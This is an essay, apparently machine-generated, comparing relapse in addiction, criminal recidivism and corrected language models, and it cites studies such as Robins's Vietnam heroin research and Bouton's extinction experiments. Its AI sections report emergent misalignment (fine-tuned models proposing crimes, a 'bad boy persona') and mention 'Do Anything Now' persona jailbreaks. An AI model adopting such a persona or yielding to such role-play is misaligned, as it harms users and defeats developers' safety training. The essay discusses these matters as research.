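# What keeps a correction of values in place, and what brings relapse, in people and in trained models

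## What counts as a correction and as a relapse

Relapse is the return of a harmful pattern of behaviour in someone who had given it up. Clinicians use the word mainly for addiction. Criminologists speak of recidivism when a person offends again after a sentence, and foster parents face a similar problem when a child from a violent home returns to old behaviour in a new home. More recently, researchers have studied something comparable in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training can remove a harmful tendency from a model, but it can come back. In each case, relapse follows a correction, which here means a deliberate change of harmful dispositions by treatment, care or training. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the word implies nothing about what a model wants or feels.

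How often corrections appear to fail depends heavily on what a researcher counts as a failure and on when she stops looking.

### Lapse and relapse

Suppose a woman who has been sober for four months drinks two glasses of wine at a wedding and then stops again. She has had a lapse, a single return to the old behaviour. If by the end of the month she is drinking every night, as she used to, she has had a relapse, a return to the old pattern. Addiction researchers have long made this distinction. In *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”*, Brown (2025) urged behaviour analysts to adopt it for severe problem behaviour such as self-injury, because they had been using "relapse" for both.

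Brown's reason is practical. She says a lapse tends to follow some change in circumstances, such as a new carer or a new room (an effect known as renewal), and fades if the treatment continues. A relapse persists, and more of the same treatment may not end it. She cites a patient whose treatment had cut self-injury by 99.9%. The rate stayed very low for 32 months, then rose abruptly and stayed up for the next 12 months, although the treatment continued throughout. This is only one patient, but the case is evidence against the assumption that every relapse begins as a lapse that somebody failed to catch.

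The assumption is harder to avoid for alcohol. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, a trial protocol, describes lapses as a necessary precursor of relapse. This is nearly true by definition, since nobody resumes heavy drinking without a first drink. The important question is how often a first drink leads back to heavy drinking.

In an early British study of opiate users, the failure rate depended heavily on how failure was defined. *What happens to opiate addicts immediately after treatment* (Gossop, Green and colleagues, 1987) followed 50 people for six months after they left an inpatient unit, all of them already withdrawn from the drug. Many used opiates within days. At six months 26 were not using, but only 12 had stayed off opiates the whole time, so 14 had lapsed and stopped again. If any use counts as failure, as many as 76%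 failed. If only use at the six-month mark counts, at most 48% did. Even the lower rate makes the treatment look slightly better than it was, because five of the 26 abstainers were in hospital or prison. Among those living in the community, 47% were off opiates, compared with 52% of the whole group.

*Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, a review, found no consensus on an operational definition of relapse (one that tells a researcher exactly what to count) and preferred to treat relapse as a process with no single moment of failure. *Examining circadian rhythm dysregulation using actigraphy among treatment-seeking individuals* counted any drinking during a 28-day follow-up as a relapse. *Effects of depressive symptoms and peripheral DAT methylation on neural reactivity*, which followed alcohol-dependent patients for a year, required drinking on at least three days in a row, and still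 counted patients as abstinent if they ended a shorter slip without further harm. Someone who drank on a single day and then stopped without further harm would therefore count as relapsed in the 28-day study but abstinent in the year-long one.

### How many people relapse after addiction treatment

With that warning, a usable relapse rate for the first year after treatment is about half, and quite possibly more. *Effectiveness of attentional bias modification training as add-on to regular treatment* reports a randomised trial at several centres with patients who had alcohol or cannabis problems. Around 60–65% of them reported a relapse within a year, compared with up to 50% in earlier work the paper cites. Their craving also rose again between the end of treatment and the six-month follow-up, and tended to end up higher than before treatment.

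Relapse rates in other settings vary widely. Therapeutic communities are residential programmes in which people in recovery live together and take part in one another's treatment. According to *Therapeutic Communities for Addictions*, a review of studies of such programmes, between 25% and 55% of participants relapsed to drug use after 12 to 18 months, though rates in individual studies ranged from 4% to 69%. In one study that followed people from a prison programme for up to three years after release, 77% relapsed, compared with 94% of a control group. So a treatment can help even if most of the people who had it relapse, and whether this programme counts as a success depends on whether it is judged by its relapse rate or by the 17-point difference from the control group.

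German courts can order offenders into addiction treatment. *Mandatory substance use treatment for justice-involved persons in Germany* reviews nine studies with follow-ups of 12 to 42 months, in which between 34.9% and 85.4% of patients used substances again after discharge. One study found 47.9% at 12 months, and another found 83.8% at an average of 30 months. The longer follow-up must explain some of this difference, because the number of patients who have ever used again can only rise over time. It cannot explain all of it, since the two studies treated different patients.

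An often-repeated relapse rate of 40% to 60% comes from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). *Review of Studies Regarding Assessment of Families Where Children Are at Risk* cites it secondhand and gives no follow-up period, which makes the figure hard to use, though it is similar to the rates in the studies above.

### How many people return to crime after prison

Studies of crime have far larger samples, but relapse is just as hard to define. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics tracks large groups of people released from state prisons. *Recidivism of State Prisoners Released in 2008 and 2012* (Durose, 2022) sets out the three choices behind any recidivism figure: the event that starts the follow-up period, the outcome, and the length of follow-up. The Bureau's most recent group left prison in 2012. Its January 2026 newsletter, *View the redesigned and updated RPE tool*, lists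 no later group, so the best national figures describe people released fourteen years ago.

The Bureau sampled 92,100 released prisoners to represent 408,300 people in 34 states. According to its report, *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021), police had arrested 62% within three years of release and 71% within five. The figures for return to prison cover only 21 states, according to an extract from the report on LexBlog (2021). The table compares these results with those for a newer group from California, taken from Davis Vanguard's *CDCR Report Finds Prop. 57 Rehabilitation Programs Linked to Lower Recidivism* (2026).

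| Outcome | US, left prison in 2012: within 3 years | US, left prison in 2012: within 5 years | California, left prison in 2020–21: within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 62% | 71% | 62.4% |
| New conviction | – | 54% | 39.5% |
| Return to prison | 39% | 46% | 20.4% |

At three years the arrest rates are nearly equal, but Californians went back to prison about half as often. Returns to prison depend on what the authorities do as well as what the person does, so the lower rate doesn't show that Californians behaved better. Some people go back for breaking a condition of parole, without any new crime, and during the pandemic California closed courts and for a time stopped admitting people to its prisons. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Compared with the people who left a year earlier, California's 2020–21 group had a lower arrest rate (62.4% against 64.2%)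 but a higher rate of return to prison (20.4% against 17.4%).

*50 States, 1 Goal* (2026), compiled by the CSG Justice Center, an American policy organisation, reports that 28% of people released from prison return within three years, down from about 35% a decade before. The fall may well be real, but states count returns differently. Oregon reports 12% and includes only people imprisoned for a new felony, while Alaska reports 57% and includes people held in jails. None of these measures counts offending directly. Arrest figures, for example, include some people who did nothing and miss many who committed offences.

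The length of follow-up has a less obvious effect. In the 2012 group, 37% were arrested in the first year after release and 26% in the fifth. In the Bureau's 2008 group, the yearly figure fell from 43% in the first year to 22% in the tenth. A longer follow-up therefore makes the correction look worse by the cumulative rate, which rises, and better by the yearly rate, and both descriptions are accurate. If an arrest in one year had no bearing on arrests in other years, the yearly rates for the 2012 group would imply that about 84% of people were arrested at least once in five years. The actual figure was 71%, so the arrests must have been concentrated among people who were arrested repeatedly. The Bureau's estimate of 1.1 million arrests over the five years, nearly four for each person arrested, supports this. The first new arrest was a lapse for some of these people and the start of a relapse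 for many, but a yes-or-no measure counts them all the same.

The Bureau's figures also differ from the addiction figures because a prison sentence is not in itself a correction, and may leave a person's dispositions unchanged. The figures therefore measure how often people return to crime after release, whatever happened to them in prison. They can be used to judge a programme only if its participants resemble the people in the sample, because rearrest rates vary widely with criminal history. Of those with ten or more earlier arrests, 81% were arrested again within five years, against 55% of those with four or fewer.

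### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, until the predictions are good. That writing includes the words of nurses and swindlers, and a pretrained model can continue either. In post-training, developers narrow this range by training the model on examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer they prefer, until it replies by default as a helpful assistant and refuses certain requests. A model's persona is the character it presents and acts from in a conversation.

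Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it in post-training, and their customers use it to adapt a model to a particular task. It usually changes the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so good conduct is not stored separately where a developer could protect it from later changes. Correcting a model means training it further so that a harmful disposition weakens or disappears. A filter that only blocks bad answers before they reach the user is not a correction, because it leaves the disposition unchanged.

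Betley and colleagues (2025) showed how easily fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour worse. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, meaning programs with flaws that an attacker could exploit. The training covered only this one kind of task, but afterwards the models also gave harmful or unethical answers to questions unrelated to programming. The paper calls this emergent misalignment. In this field, "misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions and with ordinary ethics.

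In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers extended the result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for ten ideas for making money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not have this effect, so the incorrect content was the cause. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards some answers over others, to reward a second model, o3-mini, for false information or vulnerable code. It was strongest in a version of o3-mini that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so earlier safety training apparently gave some protection, though not enough. In its written reasoning, the retrained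 o3-mini occasionally described itself as having a "bad boy persona", whereas the original sometimes referred to its role as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's researchers measured misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model a set of open-ended questions. A second language model judged each answer against a written rubric, and the misalignment score was the percentage of answers it marked as misaligned. The method is quick and repeatable, but the score depends on the questions, the rubric and the judge. When the researchers trained the insecure-code model further on secure code, its score soon fell to 0%, which means that the judge found nothing misaligned in the answers to those questions. As a measurement, this is like a diary that records no relapse during a 28-day follow-up, which is good news but doesn't show what happens over the following year.

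### When a correction may fail, and why

A corrected model may revert in three situations. The first is a new context, in which the prompts differ from those of the corrective training or resemble the original bad data (researchers call the latter conditional misalignment). The second is persona pressure, when a user draws the model into another character, as with the "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask a chatbot to play a version of itself without rules. The third is further training, perhaps for a harmless purpose. New contexts and persona pressure don't change the model's weights, so the bad behaviour can end with the conversation, which makes it comparable to a lapse. Reversion after further training is closer to a relapse, because the weights have changed and stay that way until someone trains the model again.

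Why corrections fail is disputed, and most of the dispute is about people. Consider a man who leaves a clinic sober and goes home to the street where he used to drink. One view is that surroundings hold a change in place, so his sobriety depended on being away from the bars and the friends who drink there, and going home is likely to undo it. Another is that old learning survives treatment, so the old cues can bring his habit back or help him relearn it quickly. A third is that change must reach identity, so the first question is whether he has come to see himself as a man who doesn't drink. A fourth is that support must continue, so the clinic was wrong to end its help when it discharged him. In line with this view, NIDA's *Drugs, Brains, and Behavior* compares addiction to asthma and high blood pressure, illnesses in which a relapse is a reason to resume or change the treatment.

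## The view that surroundings hold a change in place

The first of these views is that people stay changed because their daily setting has changed. This setting includes the people they spend their evenings with, what is on sale nearby and at what price, and whoever would notice if they slipped. The best-known evidence comes from American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam and mostly gave it up when they came home. Lee Robins, an American sociologist, followed them for three years. Writers have since used her results to support incompatible conclusions, often citing numbers that seem to contradict one another.

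### How Robins studied the soldiers

In 1971 two congressmen came back from Vietnam claiming that 10–15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. The army was withdrawing quickly, and President Nixon's government feared that returning addicts would overwhelm the treatment system and turn to crime to pay for the drug. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes how Nixon's new drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had the military test every soldier's urine for opiates (heroin, opium and related drugs) before he left Vietnam. A soldier who tested positive had to detoxify first, which delayed his return by up to two weeks but brought no other punishment. Jaffe also asked Robins to find out what became of the men.

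Robins drew two samples from the roughly 14,000 army enlisted men who came home in September 1971. One was a random sample of 470, and the other was 495 men who had tested positive on leaving. A few men were in both. She added the second sample because those men seemed the most likely to use heroin at home, and a random sample alone would have contained too few relapses to study. In the analysis she gave the added men less weight, so that her percentages describe all the men who returned that month.

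Interviewers reached about 96% of the chosen men eight to twelve months after their return, and asked each for a urine sample at the end of the interview. In late 1974 they went back to a smaller group. *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* (Robins, Helzer and colleagues, 1998, first presented in 1977) describes this second round. The team selected 617 men for it, and both interviews are available for 571 of them. The team also interviewed 284 men who had been eligible for the draft but had never served, matched to the veterans for age, education and home area.

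These completion rates are very high for a study of drug users, which matters because the men a follow-up study loses are often the ones doing worst. The men also had an obvious reason to lie. Robins explains in her encyclopedia entry *Vietnam: Follow-Up Study* how she protected them. Each interview carried only a number, and matching it to a name required two lists, one of which she kept in another country. Of the men whose military records showed drug use, 97% admitted it to the interviewer. The urine test results generally matched what the men said, though such tests detect only recent use.

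### Which men the percentages describe

Hall and Weier report that 34% of the men used heroin in Vietnam and about 20% had symptoms of dependence, such as sweats and trouble sleeping when they stopped. In the first year home, 10% tried the drug and just under 1% became addicted again. Other accounts of the same study give relapse rates of 5% and 12%. These figures can all be right because they are percentages of different groups over different periods.

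The 1% is a share of all the enlisted men, most of whom had never touched heroin, so it is not a relapse rate. Dividing it by the 20% who had been addicted gives a first-year relapse rate of 5%. The 12% covers a longer period. It is the share of men addicted in Vietnam who had relapsed to addiction at any time since their return, according to the three-year paper, as quoted in the online commentary *What the Infamous Heroin Study Said*.

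| Figure | Share of whom | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|
| 34–35% | All enlisted men | Used heroin in Vietnam |
| About 20% | All enlisted men | Addicted in Vietnam |
| 10% | All enlisted men | Used heroin in the first year home |
| 1% | All enlisted men | Addicted in the first year home |
| 2% | All enlisted men | Addicted in the second or third year home |
| 2.8% | All enlisted men | Addicted at any time in the three years |
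| 5% | Men addicted in Vietnam | Addicted again in the first year home |
| 12% | Men addicted in Vietnam | Addicted again at any time in the three years |

Two published figures conflict with Robins's other results. Her encyclopedia entry gives the 12% as the rate for the first year alone, but it seems to have the period wrong. Twelve percent of the 20% who had been addicted is 2.4% of all the men, which is close to her three-year total and more than twice the first-year figure she reported elsewhere. Hall and Weier write that 5% of the veterans had been addicted at some point in the three years, but Robins counted 2.8%. They may have taken the 5% from the smaller group of men addicted in Vietnam. The first-year rate is approximate because the earlier figure was 1%, but Robins's later analysis of the men interviewed twice found 1.5% addicted in the first ten months.

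About half of the men addicted in Vietnam used narcotics again after their return, but only 12% became addicted again. Robins found a similar drop at each stage among heroin users in general, whether or not they had been addicted: 35% of the enlisted men used heroin in Vietnam, 28% of those users continued at home, and 28% of those who continued became addicted there.

### Why the study favours the view

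At the time, clinicians regarded heroin addiction as close to incurable. Follow-up studies in the United States had found that more than 90% of treated heroin addicts used the drug again within a year. That figure is not quite comparable with Robins's 5%, because it counts any use and hers counts only addiction. But about half of the addicted veterans did not use heroin at all, over a period of more than a year.

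On the surroundings view, the explanation is the place each man returned to. An addict who left an American hospital usually went back to the neighbourhood where he had bought and used heroin, while nearly all veterans went home to places where they had never been addicted. Fewer than 1% of the veterans had been addicted to narcotics before they reached Vietnam.

The study also avoids a problem with most evidence on moving. People who choose to leave a bad neighbourhood may have already decided to change, and that decision, rather than the move, might explain their success. The army sent the soldiers to Vietnam and brought them home on its own timetable, whether or not they wanted to give up heroin. Jaffe's test gave them a reason to stop just before they left Vietnam, but it could not make anyone stay off the drug for three years back home.

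Once home, the men came to resemble the people around them. In their second and third years back, addiction was not significantly more common among draftees than among the men who had qualified for the draft and not served. Their earlier lives, by contrast, predicted relatively little. Robins built four scales from what the men had been like before they joined, covering their drug use, their other misconduct, their parents' behaviour, and their age, race and place of upbringing. Together the scales explained only 6% of the variation in who became addicted after the war. (Addiction after the war was rare, and rare events are hard to predict from anything, so this should not be pressed too far.)

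Most of the men also don't seem to have been fighting a constant desire. Robins's team asked former addicts who had taken no narcotics for two years whether they ever felt like taking them. A quarter said they had, and only 4% reported a real craving.

### What changed besides the place

Much more than the surroundings changed for a soldier who flew home from Saigon, and some of the changes concerned heroin in particular. This complicates the usual reading of the study, that a change of scene cures addiction.

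In Vietnam heroin was about 90% pure and a day's supply cost around $6, while in the United States a street bag was about 10% pure and cost $20. This affected how people took it. Among users in Vietnam, 67% mostly smoked heroin, 24% sniffed it and 9% injected it. At American prices and purity, injecting was the most efficient way to use it, but few of the veterans had ever injected. Most of them still said heroin was easy to get where they lived. When Robins asked why they had not used it, the main reasons they gave were fear of addiction, of damage to their health and of arrest, and the strong disapproval of friends and family.

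The men's use of other drugs helps to separate these influences. They used cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates after they returned, though they should have cut down on these too if getting away from Vietnam had been enough. Hall and Weier point out that cannabis was easy to get in America and far more acceptable than heroin. Before the war, about one in four veterans had been heavy drinkers with symptoms. The proportion fell to one in six in Vietnam, where the army allowed enlisted men only beer, but three years after their return more than a third had serious problems with alcohol, especially those who had used heroin. Some of them had apparently been drinkers who switched to heroin while it was easier to get, and then switched back.

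The price of heroin, the need to inject it and other people's disapproval therefore seem to explain much of what the popular story credits to distance. This narrows the surroundings view without refuting it, because all three are part of a person's surroundings. The drug supply can also change for people who stay where they are. Hall and Weier compare Vietnam with Australia, where cheap, pure heroin that could be smoked spread into the middle classes in the early 1990s. The supply fell abruptly at the end of 2000, for reasons that are still in dispute, and the epidemic then ended even though the users had not moved away.

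Relief from combat is a less convincing explanation. *Drugs, Vietnam, and the Vietnam veteran*, a 1976 overview, lists combat stress among the main causes of drug use in Vietnam, along with cheap drugs and the loosening of taboos at home. But the men generally used heroin behind the lines or on leave. They told Robins that they took it to get high and to cope with boredom, bad sleep and homesickness, and going home removed at least the last of these.

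Treatment explains even less of the low relapse rate. Waldorf and Biernacki, in *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction*, report that veterans who had no treatment did just as well after their return as those who had some. The few who became addicted again and sought help relapsed as often as patients at the federal hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky. Bergen-Cico, in *The “Lee Robins Study” and Its Legacy, Part Two*, credits the low rate partly to the change of environment and partly to the services veterans could use, including treatment on demand, methadone and long-term follow-up, but the results don't support the second part of that explanation.

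That last finding is also a problem for the surroundings view, because these veterans had left Vietnam too, yet they did no better in treatment than men who had become addicted at home. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* similarly reports that, over five years, addicted veterans who had served in Vietnam had much the same course of treatment as those who had not. Perhaps most people who reach a clinic have an addiction that has already persisted through a change of setting. If so, the old 90% figure described an unusually difficult group, and part of the contrast with Robins's veterans comes from comparing different kinds of people.

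### What Robins concluded

Robins's own conclusions were mainly about heroin and the people who take it. In a 1975 passage quoted by Waldorf and Biernacki, she and two colleagues wrote that people can become addicted in certain circumstances and still "avoid use in other social circumstances". She comes no closer to the popular moral in that passage, and she claims only that some people can do this. In the three-year paper, she and her colleagues argued that dependent users quit far more often than anyone had supposed, and could often use again without becoming dependent. They also thought that heroin's terrible reputation owed much to the Americans who take it, who tend to have serious problems before they start.

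The history of the men who did relapse fits this, since most of them had used drugs before they joined the army. About a quarter of the veterans had taken amphetamines, barbiturates or narcotics before service, and they made up 73% of those who became addicted afterwards. But this also fits the surroundings view, because home was where these men had taken drugs before, perhaps with friends who were still taking them. We can't tell from Robins's data whether a troubled disposition or a return to bad company explains the relapses, since the same men tended to have both. Even so, 92% of the men who had used these drugs before service did not become addicted afterwards.

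Young black men from the inner cities were the most likely to use heroin in Vietnam and to continue at home. But among the veterans who continued, older white men from outside the cities were the most likely to become addicted, at 77%, compared with 22% of the young black men from inner cities. The 77% figure comes from only nine men, so its exact value means little, but age, race and city each showed the same pattern when Robins analysed them separately. In Vietnam, where everyone could get heroin, the pattern had been the reverse.

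Her explanation was that hardly anyone around these older white men used heroin, so only someone with an unusually strong need would go to the trouble. She compared them with drinkers in the teetotal parts of the American South, where few people drink but many of those who do are alcoholics. If she is right, disapproving surroundings keep most people from using a drug but do little to restrain the few who use it anyway. That seems more accurate than the claim that a new place cures addiction, and it also explains why the veterans did so well on average while the ones in clinics did so badly.

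In a 1993 lecture Robins complained that people often dismissed her findings as a fluke of one war. Her complaint is partly fair, but Waldorf and Biernacki had reason to be cautious about applying results from men who mostly smoked heroin for a year abroad to Americans who injected it at home. Robins's study gives good evidence that many addicted people stop when their circumstances discourage drug use. It cannot show how much each circumstance contributed, because they all changed at once when the men flew home.

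### How a job or a marriage holds a person

The veterans named the disapproval of family and friends as a reason for staying off heroin. Such disapproval is central to the leading version of the surroundings view in criminology, Robert Sampson and John Laub's theory of informal social control. They set it out in *Crime in the Making* (1993) and developed it in *Shared Beginnings, Divergent Lives* (2003). Informal control is the pressure that parents, spouses, employers and neighbours exert in everyday dealings, as distinct from the formal control exercised by police, courts and prisons.

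Sampson and Laub used old files from a study by Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck. Starting around 1940, the Gluecks studied 500 boys from reform schools in Massachusetts and 500 matched boys from Boston who were not delinquent, and followed them to about the age of 32. Laub and Sampson later traced the delinquent boys through records up to the age of 70 and interviewed 52 of them. Boys with much the same bad start had gone on to very different lives, which is hard to explain by character or childhood alone.

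Their answer builds on an old idea in criminology, that people are freer to offend when their ties to others are weak. The ties that matter change with age. A boy has his parents and his school, and a grown man may have a wife and a job. Marrying or finding work can still redirect a man after years of crime, and criminologists call such an event a turning point.

Suppose a 25-year-old burglar marries and takes a steady job at a shipyard. At first he has little to lose. Over the next few years his wife puts up with a good deal from him, the foreman trusts him with better work, and he comes to owe something to both. He would now lose far more if he were arrested than he would have when he was single. People also keep track of him now, since his wife asks where he has been and the foreman notices if he is absent on a Monday. Work in the morning and dinner at a fixed hour give his days a routine,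 which leaves fewer idle evenings when he might find a chance to steal. And he sees less of the men he used to steal with, especially if the couple has moved across town. Sampson and Laub call this last effect "knifing off" the past.

The obligation builds up slowly and depends on the quality of the tie. In Sampson and Laub's account, getting married does little by itself, and a bad marriage or a week of casual labour gives a man little he would mind losing. He also doesn't need to have decided to reform. Laub and Sampson describe "desistance by default", in which many of the men found, some years into a marriage or a job, that they had stopped committing crimes and had too much invested in their new lives to start again. They accept that a man's choices matter and that he may come to see himself differently, but they don't think this new self-image has to come before he stops offending.

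However, a man who is already settling down is more likely to find a wife and keep a job, so the marriage may be a sign of the change and not its cause. Sampson and Laub tried to allow for this by comparing men with similar childhood records, but those records cannot include everything that a prospective wife or employer notices. The soldiers' flight home is better evidence in this one respect, because they went home whether or not they were ready to change.

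### Warr's account of marriage

Mark Warr, another American criminologist, accepted that married men offend less but doubted that the bond with a wife was the reason. In *Life-Course Transitions and Desistance from Crime* (1998), he argued that marriage reduces offending mostly because a married man spends less time with his friends. Young people tend to commit crimes together, and having delinquent friends is among the best predictors of delinquency.

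Warr tested the idea with the National Youth Survey, which interviewed the same young Americans repeatedly as they grew up. After they married, they spent much less time with friends and had fewer friends who broke the law. When he controlled for these differences, most of the link between marriage and offending disappeared. This fits the idea that lost friendships were the mechanism, but doesn't prove it. Some of the men may have drifted away from their friends first and married as a result. In other cases the wife's disapproval may have driven the friends away, which would be a form of Sampson and Laub's informal control.

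The two accounts make different predictions about a man who loves his wife but still spends every Friday with his old gang, and one who is bored by his wife but lives in a distant suburb and never sees the gang. If the marital bond prevents relapse, the first man should be less likely to relapse. If Warr is right, the second should be. The difference also matters in practice, because a probation officer can do something about whom a man sees on Fridays but very little about his marriage.

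### What should happen if the view is right

If surroundings hold a change in place, people who return to the setting of their old behaviour should often relapse, and people who stay away seldom should. The risk should begin when a person returns, however long ago treatment ended. A man who loses the job or marriage that kept him steady should be at greater risk again, and on Warr's account most of all if he also takes up with his old friends. A new setting should also help people who never meant to reform. This prediction is where the view differs most sharply from theories that put a change of mind first.

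Robins's study tests only half of this view. It shows that relapse was uncommon among men who left the place where they had become addicted. As far as her results show, none of them went back to live in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and pure, so nobody knows how many would have relapsed there. Their recovery might have been permanent by 1974, or it might have lasted only as long as heroin stayed expensive and their families disapproved. If the view is right, the second possibility is true, at least for many of the men. People who return to their old surroundings and remain changed are evidence against the view, as are people who relapse in a new town where nobody knows them or sells the drug.

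## The view that old learning survives and returns with its cues

Nobody could send Robins's veterans back to Vietnam to see whether they would take up heroin again, but psychologists can run a similar experiment with rats. They teach a rat a habit in one chamber, get rid of the habit in another, and then return the rat to the first chamber, where the habit usually comes back within minutes.

Such experiments are the main evidence for the view that treatment leaves the old learning intact. On this view, a man who has stopped drinking still has everything he learned about drinking. Newer learning holds it back, but works best in the place where he acquired it, which may be a clinic he never returns to. The American psychologist Mark Bouton has worked on this idea since the 1970s, and his review *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002) is still the usual reference for it.

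### What extinction does to a habit

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the reward or danger that taught it stops coming. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. If a tone regularly comes before an electric shock, for example, a rat begins to freeze when it hears the tone. In operant conditioning, the animal learns that its own action has a result, such as that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet. An experimenter can extinguish the fear by playing the tone without the shock, and the lever pressing by no longer delivering pellets. After enough trials, the rat behaves much as if it had never learned the response.

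The obvious explanation is that the rat has unlearned the habit. The best-known mathematical account of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, has this consequence. In its simplest form,

ΔV = k(λ − V)

Here V is the strength of the link between tone and shock, ΔV is the change in V on one trial, k is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and λ is 1 if the shock follows the tone and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose k is 0.2 and training has brought V close to 1. Each tone without a shock then reduces V by a fifth, so after 20 such tones V is about 0.01. V is the only record of the rat's history in the equation, so an extinguished rat should be the same as an untrained one. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, this prediction is the model's main weakness, and researchers widely accept that it is wrong.

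Bouton proposes instead that extinction adds a second memory and leaves the first in place. The tone now has two meanings, and the setting determines which one the rat acts on, much as a shout of "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The first memory carries over well to new places, but the memory of extinction carries over badly, apparently because the rat learned it second. When rats learn that a signal means no shock without having feared it before, that learning carries over quite well. Bouton suggests that animals store whatever they learn second about a signal as an exception that holds only where they learned it. If people do the same, whatever a child learns first about drink or violence has an advantage over anything a therapist teaches later, so Bouton argues for more effort on prevention.

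### Renewal in three designs

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response when the setting changes. Researchers label renewal experiments with three letters, one each for the settings of learning, extinction and testing. In an ABA experiment, a rat learns a response in chamber A, undergoes extinction in chamber B and is tested back in A.

*Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with sixteen rats in chambers that differed in their walls, floors and smell (one smelled of lemon, another of Pine-Sol). The rats pressed a lever for food in one chamber (A) for five daily half-hour sessions. They then had four sessions in another chamber (B), where pressing produced nothing, and their pressing died away. On the last day, each rat spent ten minutes in each chamber, still without food. The rats pressed more than ten times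 as often in A as in B.

The ABA result has two possible causes, because the rat has both left the chamber where extinction took place and returned to one where pressing the lever used to be rewarded. The AAB and ABC designs separate these causes by testing the rat in a chamber where pressing was never rewarded. In an AAB experiment, learning and extinction took place in the same chamber and the test in a different one, and pressing still rose by 67%. In an ABC experiment, all three chambers differed, and 15 of 16 rats pressed more in C than in B. Leaving the place of extinction was therefore enough to bring back some of the habit.

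Other laboratories have had less success with these two designs. Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, trained rats to expect alcohol or sugar water after a sound, and counted how often the rats went to the drinking port when they heard it. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Design | Where the test takes place | Rats responding more than in the extinction setting: Bouton and colleagues (food) | The same: Khoo and colleagues (alcohol or sugar) |
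|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Original setting | 48 of 48 | 19 of 23 |
| AAB | New setting, after learning and extinction in the same place | 43 of 48 | 6 of 23 |
| ABC | New setting, after learning and extinction in different places | 15 of 16 | 15 of 23 |

In the AAB design, the alcohol-trained rats responded less in the new chamber. Khoo and colleagues suggest that Bouton's rats did better because they had received a few food pellets in every chamber before training, which gave them some reason to expect food in the "new" one. The order of strength also varies with the task. In rats that had learned to avoid something unpleasant, *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports renewal of similar strength in all three designs. For food and drugs, though, the risk of going back to the old setting is much better established than that of going somewhere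 new. A patient who leaves a clinic for an unfamiliar town should therefore do better than one who goes home. The surroundings view makes the same prediction, but if the old learning survives, the patient who moved has only avoided its cues.

More extinction doesn't prevent renewal. Tripling the extinction sessions from 4 to 12 left AAB renewal just as strong. In an earlier experiment that Bouton describes, rats heard a tone with a shock eight times and then without a shock 84 times. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of the tones without a shock, but the fear still came back in the original chamber. A longer stay in a clinic may therefore add less protection against relapse than its length suggests.

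A setting can be a place, but it can also be a drug state, a mood, hunger or recent events. Rats that lost a fear while on a tranquilliser became afraid again without the drug, so a patient who overcomes a fear on medication may become afraid again when he stops taking it. The nearest comparison in language models is conditional misalignment.

### Time, reminders and relearning

An extinguished response can also return in the setting where it disappeared, simply because time has passed. This is called spontaneous recovery. Pavlov saw it in his dogs, which had stopped salivating at a signal but began again after a rest. In one experiment from Bouton's laboratory, rats learned to fear a tone, then lost the fear as they learned that the tone signaled food. When they heard the tone again 28 days later, the fear was back. Bouton regards time as another kind of context, so a rat tested a month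 later is in effect in a new place. In support of this view, a brief signal from the extinction sessions, repeated just before the test, reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal.

In reinstatement, an extinguished response returns after the original reward or shock occurs on its own. In a typical experiment, researchers extinguish a rat's fear of a tone and then give the rat a few shocks without the tone. The next day it fears the tone again. In Bouton's experiments, the fear returned only if the rat had received those shocks in the chamber where it was tested, so reinstatement seems to depend on the rat learning that the chamber is dangerous.

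Reacquisition is the relearning of an extinguished response when the reward returns, and it is often faster than the original learning. Napier and colleagues (1992) taught rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the blink and taught it again. The rabbits relearned it significantly faster than other rabbits learned it for the first time. But after many extinction trials, rats can relearn a fear more slowly than they first acquired it.

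Bouton's explanation of the difference may also explain how a lapse becomes a relapse. During the original training, one rewarded trial usually followed another, so a recent reward is a cue that more will come. When experimenters mixed rewarded and unrewarded trials after extinction, rats responded strongly after a reward and weakly after a trial without one. A smoker has usually smoked many cigarettes in a row, so one cigarette may be a cue for the next. Occasional rewards during extinction seem to weaken the cue. Rats that received food on one extinction trial in eight relearned more slowly, though their responding had fallen less during extinction. If smokers are similar, practice at stopping after one cigarette might protect them from relapse, but that is a large extrapolation from experiments on rats and food.

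Losing a newer reward can also revive an old response. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines resurgence as the return of an extinguished behaviour when conditions worsen for the behaviour that replaced it. A man who gave up stealing for a job and then lost the job would be at risk of this. Sampson and Laub would say that he now has less to lose by stealing, and a learning theorist would add that his old habit had survived.

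### What sets off drug seeking in rats

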